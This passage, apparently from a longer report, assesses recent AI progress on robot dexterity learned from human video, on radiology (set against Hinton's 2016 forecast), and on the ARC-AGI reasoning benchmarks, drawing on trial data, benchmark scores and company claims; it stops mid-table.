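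Better prediction of human hands also went with better robot performance. After fine-tuning on five tasks, the average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The tasks were delicate:

- rolling up a shirt
- separating one card from a deck and sorting it
- moving fruit with tongs
- unscrewing a bottle cap
- transferring liquid with a syringe

The completion score gives partial credit, so it sometimes makes the robots look closer to finishing than they were. In the tongs task, a robot scored 0.4 for grasping the tongs even if it never touched the fruit. The robots also had help from people, who recorded 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each task except the shirt, which had 20. Each trained model attempted each task only 10 to 16 times, so the individual scores are imprecise.

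A further experiment needed much less robot data. Zheng and colleagues first gave the model matched recordings of people and robots doing similar tasks on a table, then added one robot demonstration of a new task and 100 human demonstrations for each object. The robot succeeded 88% of the time at folding a shirt and 55% at unscrewing water bottles. Models that skipped either the large video collection or the matched recordings failed. The robots were probably slow, since NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) plays its videos of them at eight times normal speed.

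Lin and colleagues found less benefit from human video. They trained models on compressed codes for the motion in each clip, and this helped only when they had little data from the target robot. Written descriptions of the same clips did help. The two results are compatible, because Zheng and colleagues extracted the position of each finger joint, while Lin and colleagues used much coarser information. Lin and colleagues suggest that detailed hand movements may be more useful.

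Companies have made larger claims about scaling. Generalist says that in November 2025 its GEN-0 model became the first to show that scaling laws exist in robotics. In August 2026, six months after *EgoScale*, Dyna Robotics claimed the "first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data". A falling error does not by itself show that more data will bring robots to human level, because the error may level off or the last improvements may need far more data than anyone can collect.

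### What Generalist and Genesis claim

In April 2026 Generalist announced GEN-1, which it describes as the first general-purpose model to master simple physical tasks. The company trained the base model without any robot data, then fine-tuned it with about one hour of robot data for each task. It reports these success rates:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
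| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The headline comparison of 99% with 64% is therefore based on three tasks, which Generalist chose. The company does not give the number of attempts behind each percentage, but it does report some continuous runs. Its robots folded 200 boxes, packed over 100 phones and folded 86 T-shirts in a row without human intervention, and one packed blocks more than 1,800 times. If all 200 boxes were good, the failure rate for folding boxes is probably below about 1.5%. However, the company may have picked its best run, and a run without intervention can still include badly folded boxes.

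GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for GEN-0 and π0 on identical boxes. It packed a phone in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0. Generalist says the robots can work faster than the people who demonstrated the tasks to them. But those people may not have been working at full speed, and the company gives no times for experienced packers. The box time also excludes fetching the box, which a worker's hourly output would include.

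The company acknowledges that some tasks fell short of 99% success and that some jobs need more than that, since a factory may repeat a task thousands of times a day. Its results are still a large improvement on the robot hands of 2021. OpenAI's hand usually failed before finishing one Rubik's cube, while GEN-1 repeated several useful jobs for long periods with much less training on each.

*GENE-26.5: Advancing Robotic Manipulation to Human Level* (Genesis AI, 2026) claims a wider range of skills. It presents robots that cook, pipette liquids, bundle cables and solve a Rubik's cube with two hands. One model does all of these tasks, and the videos play at normal speed. The cooking sequence lasts four minutes and has more than 20 steps, including cracking an egg with one hand. In the laboratory sequence, the robot screws on a cap one centimetre wide. Genesis says that most of the model's difficult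 skills needed less than an hour of robot data, after pretraining on over 200,000 hours of data.

The Rubik's cube allows a rough comparison with OpenAI's 2019 robot hand. Both systems used ordinary software to work out the solution. Genesis used two hands, which makes holding the cube much easier. However, its model also does other jobs, while OpenAI spent months training a network for the cube alone. Genesis does not give a success rate, so we can't tell whether its robot is more reliable.

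The claim of "human level" has the same problem. Genesis presents videos of successful attempts without saying how many failed, and it does not compare the robot's times with those of a cook or laboratory technician. The company calls manipulation an unsolved problem and describes human level as its goal. Its videos are good evidence that a robot can do these tasks, but not that it can do them as well as a person.

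### Brooks's objection about touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum company iRobot and once led MIT's AI laboratory, doubts that video can teach robots human dexterity. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he points out that human hands have thousands of touch sensors, which people use constantly to adjust their grip. Video shows how a hand moves but not what it feels. Brooks cites an experiment in which a person tried to light a match with numbed fingertips. She could still see the match and move her fingers, but the task took several times as long.

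He also argues that deep learning succeeded with speech and images because engineers had spent decades learning how to record and process them, and that they have no comparable experience with touch. More video would not solve this if it lacks the information that matters most.

The robots in *EgoScale* received camera images, an instruction and the positions of their own joints, but no touch data. They could still sometimes separate a single card from a deck, use tongs and push a syringe's plunger, so robots can learn some fine finger skills without recorded touch. Joint positions may supply a little of the missing information, because a finger that presses on something stops short of its target position.

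But Brooks's main claim is about human-level dexterity, which these robots did not reach. They were slow and often failed, and in the bottle test they sometimes lost their grip on the bottle after removing the cap. Touch might have helped, although the experiment did not test this. GEN-1 is a weaker test of his argument, because Generalist's wearable devices may capture more about contact than video does.

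Some developers are now adding touch to their training data. Genesis uses gloves that record pressure across the hand. *Ego2Real* (2026) trains robots on first-person demonstrations that record both touch and vision, while *Ego2Contact* (2026) tries to predict touch from ordinary video. If prediction works well, developers could get some of the missing information from videos they already have, which would weaken Brooks's objection. If robots need real touch recordings, most of the million hours that Dyna claims will be less useful than they appear.

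Researchers could settle this by training the same model with and without touch data, then comparing the two versions on delicate tasks as the amount of video grows. Brooks would be right if the version without touch stopped improving while still well below human level. So far, the evidence contradicts only the stronger claim that robots cannot learn any useful dexterity from video.

### Which part of the stall has ended

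The stall in manipulation ends when robots match ordinary skilled people on the whole task, so the results have to be judged by how new the situations were, how much help the robots had and how people would have done:

| Result | How new was the test? | Human help for each task | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota trials, 2025 | Familiar tasks, then five new ones in the laboratory | Demonstrations for fine-tuning | None |
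| Lin and colleagues | Three new tasks in the laboratory | 200 demonstrations | None |
| *EgoScale* | Five tasks in matched laboratory scenes | Usually 100 demonstrations | None |
| π0.7 | New rooms, a new robot and some new appliances | From none to step-by-step coaching | Matched remote operators at folding shirts |
| GEN-1 | Repetitive jobs at fixed workstations | About an hour of robot data | Faster than its demonstrators, but not timed against experienced workers |
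| GENE-26.5 | Demonstrations chosen by the company | Usually under an hour of robot data | None |

The capability stall may be over for a few repetitive jobs, such as folding one type of box. Generalist's figures are high enough to make this plausible. An outside group could check by having a robot and an experienced packer fold the same type of box for a full shift, then comparing both their speed and how many boxes they folded badly.

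The capability stall continues for manipulation as a whole. The hardest part is now getting robots to combine skills in new situations, recover from mistakes and do both at a useful speed, rather than getting a robot hand to perform a particular skill once. π0.7 is the strongest evidence of progress on new situations, but its best results with unfamiliar appliances depended on a person's guidance.

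Robots can be useful before the stall ends. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to other companies through an online service. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader that fills dump trucks in Utah with nobody inside, and a robot that, after four days of work on the model, smooths the rough edges of spacers used in its own assembly. It gives no success rates for either.

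Its customers improve their robots by collecting demonstrations, training the model, testing it and using the failures to decide what to record next. Problems have included a garment that was inside out, an ingredient that kept falling out of a scoop and a part that landed in the wrong position. A new worker could usually deal with all three on the first day.

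## Radiology and the forecast that AI would replace radiologists

Radiology looked much easier to automate than driving or handling objects. Scans are digital files, hospitals store millions of them, and software can read them without controlling a vehicle or robot. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who later won a Nobel Prize, predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. AI now matches or beats radiologists on some narrow tasks, but they still do better on many kinds of difficult scans, and the United States has more radiologists than it did in 2016.

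### What Hinton said

Hinton made the forecast in Toronto, at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. *Is the Singularity Near*, a page on a medical imaging teaching site, quotes him as saying, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists "within 5 years", because the software would get much more experience. He then said it might take ten years, but that there were already plenty of radiologists.

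The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Hinton shared the stage with Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, two other leading AI researchers, and that nobody challenged him. In *AI versus MD*, Mukherjee (2017) reports that Hinton repeated the forecast to him, including the ten-year figure. Many later accounts mention only the five-year figure.

In 2023 Hinton predicted that deep learning would take another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, according to The New Republic. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that his original forecast had been too broad and that he had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (Lohr, 2025, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*).

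In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton gave two reasons for his mistaken forecast. He had not expected that making scans cheaper to read would lead to so many more of them. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who didn't much like people and spent all his time interpreting scans.

The forecast and the advice that came with it combine three claims:

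- AI reads a particular type of image better than radiologists do.
- AI reads everything that radiologists read.
- The job of radiologist disappears.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction about diagnosis, which was within his expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists, which also depended on hospitals, patients and the law.

### CheXNet and pneumonia

A year after the forecast, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues at Stanford University claimed in *CheXNet* (2017) that their program detected pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They trained the program, a 121-layer neural network, on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of over 100,000 chest X-rays labeled for 14 diseases.

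Four radiologists labelled a separate set of test images. The team then compared them with the program by F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of positive calls that were correct) with recall *R* (the share of true cases found):

*F*1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

On a scale where 1 is perfect, CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The team had no independent proof of who had pneumonia, so it scored each reader by agreement with the others. The scores were low because the radiologists often disagreed about which X-rays showed pneumonia.

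Critics also found problems with the training data. Software had extracted the labels from written hospital reports. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner checked the labels against the images and found that positive labels were correct less often than the dataset's documentation claimed, mostly by 10% to 30%.

Some labels also overlapped. HackerNoon's *Will the computer see you now* points out that pneumonia is a form of consolidation, which is a form of infiltration, yet the dataset treats all three as separate diseases. Doctors diagnose pneumonia partly from symptoms, and a patient with a weak immune system can have it without any sign on the X-ray.

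These faults do not by themselves invalidate the comparison, because the radiologists labelled the test images directly. But the test measured the ability to judge whether an X-ray looked like pneumonia to other radiologists, which is a narrower skill than diagnosing the disease in a patient.

### The Swedish breast screening trial

Breast screening provides much stronger evidence, because researchers can follow the women afterwards to find out which cancers the readers missed. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support.

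The AI gave each mammogram in its group a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results showed 44% less screen reading and 29% more cancers detected.

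The latest results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. They include cancers that the readers missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later. These are the trial's main figures:

| Outcome | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
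| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) tested whether AI support was no more than 20% worse than double reading. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 1.18. This result is within the 20% limit, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because chance could explain the difference.

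The extra detections are also hard to interpret. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists might have found many of the remaining extra cancers at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds could show how many were of each kind.

MASAI is still the best evidence that AI improves the reading of one type of image. It was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography with reported results when AuntMinnie covered it in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test whether AI alone reads them better.

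### New hospitals and unusual cases

A program that does well at one hospital may do much worse at another, where the machines, patients and practices differ. In 2018 researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from their own hospital and from the collection used to train CheXNet. They measured how often it ranked an X-ray with pneumonia above one without, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. The network ranked them correctly 93% of the time on new images from the same sources, but only 82% on images from Indiana University.

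The network had learned to use the hospital an image came from as a shortcut. It could identify the hospital almost perfectly, and pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34%) than in the public collection (about 1%). It could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well in those images without any evidence from the lungs, but the shortcut didn't help with the images from Indiana.

An average can also hide poor performance on one kind of patient. Oakden-Rayner calls this hidden stratification and examines it in his thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021). For example, most patients with a collapsed lung in the public X-rays already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network trained on these images ranked cases correctly 94% of the time when there was a drain, but only 77% of the time for untreated patients,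 who most needed the diagnosis.

Rare diseases make both problems worse. A hospital may have only a few examples of one, too few to train a network or even to measure how often it fails. Hinton expected software to outperform radiologists because it would train on more scans than any person could see, but there may be few scans of a rare disease.

### Radiology's Last Exam

Deena Mousa, in an article that Gans quotes, explains that most approved radiology tools answer one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest scan shows lung nodules. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of these tools to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

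General AI models can attempt any image, so they are a better test of whether AI can read everything. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on 50 difficult X-ray, CT and MRI cases, each with one correct diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Four radiologists and four trainees took the same test. A correct diagnosis earned one point and a partly correct one earned half a point.

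In November 2025 the same group tested Google's new model, Gemini 3 Pro, on the same cases, as described in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The combined results were:

| Reader | Score |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% on the web, 57% through the programming interface |
| Trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
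| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The best AI score nearly doubled in about three months, but the trainees' reported score may be too low. Datta and colleagues also report that trainees scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which would average about 56%. If those figures are right, Gemini 3 Pro was roughly level with the trainees rather than ahead.

The group published a larger version in July 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. Readers now had to rate their confidence and could answer "I don't know", which scored zero. A confident correct answer earned full points, and a confident wrong one lost the same number. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. The top AI model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

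Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone, so much of the remaining gap came from confident mistakes. Models specialised for medicine did much worse because many of them answered almost every case and were often wrong. This matters in a hospital because a reader who admits doubt can pass uncertain cases to a colleague. Otherwise, someone has to check all of the reader's work.

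The test uses unusually hard cases, so its scores do not measure everyday accuracy. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* puts the average human error rate for diagnostic images at 3% to 5%. The first version of the test also excluded cases that needed laboratory results or several kinds of scan, which radiologists often have to combine.

*ABRA* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do more of a radiologist's work, including operating the software radiologists use to view scans. Most agents used the software well when given the correct findings, completing the marking task almost every time. When the agents had to find the abnormalities themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 1.00 to 0.02, and the best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, scored only 0.25.

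Developers of specialised systems claim better results. In June 2026 the company Harrison.ai said that its model Harrison.Rad 1.5 had passed one part of the qualifying exam for British radiologists. *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model* (2026) reports that the model's median score was 86.5, against an average pass mark of 73.2, and that no other AI model the company tested passed. The model passed only 24.3% of the papers in an older format of the exam.

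Harrison.ai ran these tests itself, and its comparisons with general models may partly reflect writing style. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.7 may have scored lowest on one measure because its answers did not follow the expected radiology format. The company presents its model as a tool for drafting reports that a radiologist then reviews and signs.

### When radiologists and AI work together

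In theory, a radiologist with AI should do better than either alone. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gives the example of AI that finds 95% of lung nodules and a radiologist who finds 90%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 0.5% of the nodules (5% of 10%), so together they could find 99.5%. But they would also raise false alarms, and the radiologist would have to know when to trust the AI.

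Knowable Magazine describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI's answer, which the researchers had sometimes made wrong on purpose. Even the most experienced group became much less accurate when the answer was wrong, giving the correct rating about 45% of the time, compared with 82% when it was right. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

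Radiologists can also trust AI too little. In a 2023 experiment, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pranav Rajpurkar, who had led the work on CheXNet, had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI was more accurate than nearly two-thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, so many of them did no better with the AI than it did alone. The predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was unsure.

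The researchers concluded that hospitals should usually give a case to either the AI or a radiologist, not both. MASAI applied part of this idea when it used AI to select which mammograms needed a second radiologist. That may help explain why AI support worked in Sweden, although the radiologists there also saw the AI's marks and the two studies involved different diseases.

Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that people need to check it. The Decoder describes a Polish study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel with a camera. After the doctors in the study began using AI regularly, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop.

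### Jobs, pay and the work of a radiologist

Demand for radiologists has risen since 2016. Lohr reports the Mayo Clinic's staff figure, Gans quotes the number of training places from Mousa, and the other figures come from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic | Over 400 in 2025, up 55% since 2016 |
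| Active radiologists in the US | Up about 10% in ten years |
| Open job postings in the US | 7,469 in May 2026, including 1,470 open for more than 60 days |
| Average US pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year |
| US training places | A record 1,208 in 2025, up 4% in a year |
| US caseload | Up 25% from 2018 to early 2025 |

The Mayo Clinic's 55% growth was much faster than the profession's, so it is a poor guide to radiologists in general. The clinic also uses AI heavily, with more than 250 models across its departments. One measures kidney volume, which saves the radiologist Theodora Potretzke 15 to 30 minutes each time. She is happy to use it for measurement but does not let AI interpret scans.

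The forecast may have affected the supply of radiologists. Wachter writes in *Premature Autopsy* that graduates of US medical schools filled only 41% of radiology training places in 2020, as students worried about the future of the field. The other 59% did not necessarily stay empty, because graduates from elsewhere can fill them. An ageing population and wider health insurance also increased demand, regardless of AI.

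Reading images is a smaller part of the job than Hinton assumed. Mousa says diagnosis takes up about a third of a radiologist's time. Radiologists spend the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and checking which scans patients need. Some also carry out procedures, such as guiding instruments through blood vessels.

Even if AI did all the reading, radiologists could still work full-time if the number of scans grew enough. They would need two-thirds of their present time for the same number of scans, so a 50% increase would bring them back to full-time work if their other work grew in proportion. Some duties, such as teaching, would probably grow more slowly, so the necessary increase might be larger.

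Gans argues that radiologists were an obvious target for automation and that their success should make people less worried about other jobs. But AI does not do all the reading, so radiologists have not yet had to compete with a system that can do their whole job. Their success is reassuring about tools that take over part of a job, but much less so about AI that can do all of it.

### Clearance, payment and liability

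By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology. The FDA clears each device for a stated use, so a hospital can't use a tool for finding lung nodules to report on the whole chest. Mousa says developers must also get new approval when they retrain a model, although the FDA can approve some planned changes in advance. In eye screening, by contrast, the FDA has cleared software that gives a result without a doctor reading the image.

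Payment rules also favour a human reader. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that relied on AI alone would lose this income even if the AI made fewer mistakes than a physician.

It is also unclear who would be responsible if AI missed a cancer. A fault in widely used software could harm patients at hundreds of hospitals, whereas a radiologist's bad habit affects only that radiologist's patients. Mousa says this makes insurers reluctant to cover automated diagnosis.

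These obstacles matter most for narrow tasks that AI already does well. For example, they could keep radiologists reading normal mammograms long after software could safely do so. But removing every rule would not let AI replace radiologists, because hospitals would still need someone to read the scans that AI gets wrong and to do the rest of the job.

### The case that Hinton was right about the direction

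Hinton's defenders think the jobs figures are the wrong test of his forecast. Knowable Magazine credits him with "prescience" because radiologists now work with AI that matches or exceeds them at some tasks. Gans thinks AI has had a massive impact on radiology, roughly as Hinton predicted, though it handles only a small share of the possible uses. Scores on Radiology's Last Exam also support Hinton, since general models went from far below trainees to nearly the accuracy of radiologists in less than a year.

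Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted only on a few difficult ones. He argues that software will keep improving while people will not. *Is the Singularity Near*, by a retired radiologist, similarly predicted in 2022 that computers would read scans faster and more accurately than the best radiologists within a decade.

But Hinton gave dates, and almost any progress would satisfy the much weaker claim of "right direction". A comment in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton* made the forecast clearly testable by specifying that deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely by November 2026, apart from any legal requirement for a doctor. AI has not passed that test. In image analysis alone, it has succeeded for some types of scan and is close to radiologists' accuracy in one hard general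 test, but it has not beaten them overall.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists has held up worse than his prediction. Training a radiologist in the United States takes ten or eleven years after college, so a student who entered medical school in 2016 to become one would be finishing about now, when thousands of radiologist positions are vacant.

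## The ARC reasoning puzzles, from five years of slow progress to rapid gains

People take about 30 seconds to solve an average puzzle in the first version of ARC, but AI programs scored below ordinary people on it from 2019 until December 2024. AI then went from 3% to over 90% on a harder version in 14 months, and from under 1% to human level on a set of puzzle games in about six months.

### What an ARC task looks like

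François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A very easy task might look like this:

- First example: a black 3-by-3 grid has one blue cell in the top-left corner. In the second grid, the whole top row is blue.
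- Second example: the grid has one red cell in the middle of the bottom row. In the second grid, the whole bottom row is red.
- Test: the grid has one green cell at the right-hand end of the middle row.

The answer is a black grid with a green middle row, and the solver must get every cell right. Real tasks have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and often combine several ideas, such as counting shapes and then moving them.

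In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it has not seen before. By this definition, a program that plays superb Go after millions of practice games may not be very intelligent. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) summarises his complaint that the AI of the time needed a huge amount of training and did well only in situations like those it had trained on.

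Chollet therefore gave every task its own rule and only a few examples, so that neither memorised answers nor large data sets would help much. He also limited the required knowledge to basic ideas people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another.

### How well people do

*H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024) tested 1,729 people on the 800 public tasks. Participants averaged 76.2% on the 400 training tasks and 64.2% on the 400 evaluation tasks, which are harder. For 790 of the 800 tasks, at least one person found the solution within three attempts.

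The share of tasks that at least one person solves is usually higher than the average person's score. If ten people each have an independent 30% chance of solving a task, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. A claim that "humans can solve 100%" of a test can therefore be true even if the average person fails a third of it.

Two people who took ARC's private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every task, according to the 2024 technical report from ARC Prize, the group that now runs ARC. Two people are too few to represent the public, but their scores are a reasonable benchmark for top human performance.

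### Program search and the first language models

The first large ARC contest, held in 2020 on the competition site Kaggle, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by program search, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation is a non-profit that Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop later set up to run ARC. Program search has four steps:

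1. A programmer writes a library of small operations, such as flipping a grid or extending a cell to the right.
2. The software strings these operations together in every possible order, up to some maximum length.
3. It runs each combination on the example grids and discards any that gives a wrong output.
4. It applies a surviving combination to the test grid.

In the easy task above, the rule "extend the cell to the right" works for the blue cell but fails for the red one, which has a black cell on its left. The rule "extend the cell in both directions" works for both cells.

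The number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 sequences of two and 100 million sequences of four. More computing power helps search longer sequences, but it can't solve a task that needs an operation the programmer left out. Program search remained the main approach for three years, and the best score on the private tasks was still only about 33% at the start of 2024.

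Language models did even worse when they had to give an answer directly. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, although OpenAI had vastly increased its models' training in between. According to the foundation, such models can recall and blend patterns from their training data but cannot work out a new rule.

Language models were more useful for writing programs. In June 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each task and kept those that reproduced the examples. His system solved about 50% of a set of public evaluation tasks. This was still program search, but GPT-4o could propose likely rules without a hand-written library.

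### Test-time training and the 2024 prize

The ARC Prize Foundation offered over $1 million in 2024, and 1,430 teams entered. The winning score was 53.5% on the private tasks. The main advance was test-time training, in which a neural network continues to learn while it is taking the test:

1. Before the contest, the team trains a network on many ARC-like tasks.
2. For each new task, the software hides one of the examples and has the network predict its output from the others. It does this with each example in turn.
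3. It makes more practice material by rotating the grids, reflecting them and swapping their colours. A rotated version of the easy task, for instance, has coloured columns instead of rows.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce its errors on this material, then has it solve the test grid.

If the task has *K* examples, each with an input *x* and an output *y*, the software adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce

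−Σ log *p*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, the other examples), summed over *i* = 1 to *K*

This sum is small when the network gives every correct output a high probability. The method overcomes a weakness of ordinary neural networks, which stop learning when training ends and so have to handle a new rule with what they already know.

### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI's o3 used a third method, long reasoning. The model writes out a possible rule, checks it against the examples and tries another if that one fails. OpenAI trained its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems that software can check.

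On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that o3 had scored 75.7% on a set of 100 semi-private tasks, which outside companies can see only when they handle the test. The model produced 6 answers to each task. With about 172 times as much computing power, it produced 1,024 answers to each task and scored 87.5%.

ARC Prize first estimated that the cheaper setting cost about $20 per task. At the same price for computing, the expensive setting would have cost about $3,400. ARC Prize later raised its estimate for the cheaper setting to $200, based on the price of a comparable OpenAI model. A person would do a task for about $5.

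OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks. Gary Marcus and other critics objected that people can solve ARC tasks without such practice, and that earlier language models had not been trained for the test. Defenders replied that Chollet had published the training tasks for this purpose, that contest teams used them too, and that the scored tasks were hidden.

Training on the public tasks could not give o3 the hidden answers, but it could teach o3 the format and the kinds of rule to expect. OpenAI never published results for the same model without that training, which would have been the best test of its effect. OpenAI says it did not deliberately train the o3 it released in April 2025 on ARC tasks. That version scored 53% at a medium setting, but it also used less computing power than the earlier one, so the lower score does not isolate the effect of the training.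 The score was still about ten times GPT-4o's, so practice on ARC tasks cannot explain most of the improvement.

The December result ended the stall on ARC-AGI-1 if models are compared with the average person in LeGris and Vong's study, who scored 64.2% on a different set of tasks. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, several models had reached 98.5%, level with the two best people.

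### ARC-AGI-2

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids, but a task may require applying several rules in sequence or inferring what a symbol means. People take about 300 seconds per task, ten times as long as on ARC-AGI-1. More than 400 untrained people tried the tasks, and each task was solved by at least two of them, though the average tester scored about 60%.

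The best AI score in May 2025 was 3.0%, from o3. By December, the winner of that year's contest had reached 24% at $0.20 per task, using test-time training on a small network. ARC Prize reported that Anthropic's commercial model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November.

Part of this rise probably came from practice on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer can do this on a huge scale. The developer has a model invent ARC-like tasks, solve them and check the solutions, then trains it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such tasks, few of the hidden test tasks would be truly new to the model.

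The foundation believes this has happened, either on purpose or by accident. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the prompt used to test Google's Gemini 3 did not mention ARC or explain which number meant which colour. In its reasoning, the model still correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". This is good evidence that it had trained on ARC material, but not that it had seen the private tasks.

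A correct answer can come from the wrong rule. In the easy task above, a model that reads the colours as numbers could fill the row containing the largest number. That works because the black background is 0, but it would fail if the background had the largest number. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models came close to human accuracy, and sometimes passed it, on simple ARC-style tasks in text form, but the rules they gave relied on such surface features more often than people's did.

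### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to explore, discover what the objects do, work out how to win and then carry out a plan over several levels. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two completed every level on their first try.

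The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for that level is

*S* = (*h*/*a*)², with *h*/*a* capped at 1.15

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. The baseline was originally the second-best tester's action count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky early choice by a tester could make this standard too strict, so the foundation switched to roughly the median count among people who finished the level.

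Under this scoring, a model that finished every level with four times the baseline number of actions would score only 6.25%, so low results are easy to misread. In the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto took a score of 7.8% to mean that the model had solved fewer than one game in ten.

In March the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached the 7.8% that Alberto described, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test setup and 99.9% on a different one.

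### Why Astra had two scores

The two setups use different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and sends back its moves. With the standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after each move, except for any notes it wrote down. The other harness, Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the record gets too long.

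ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
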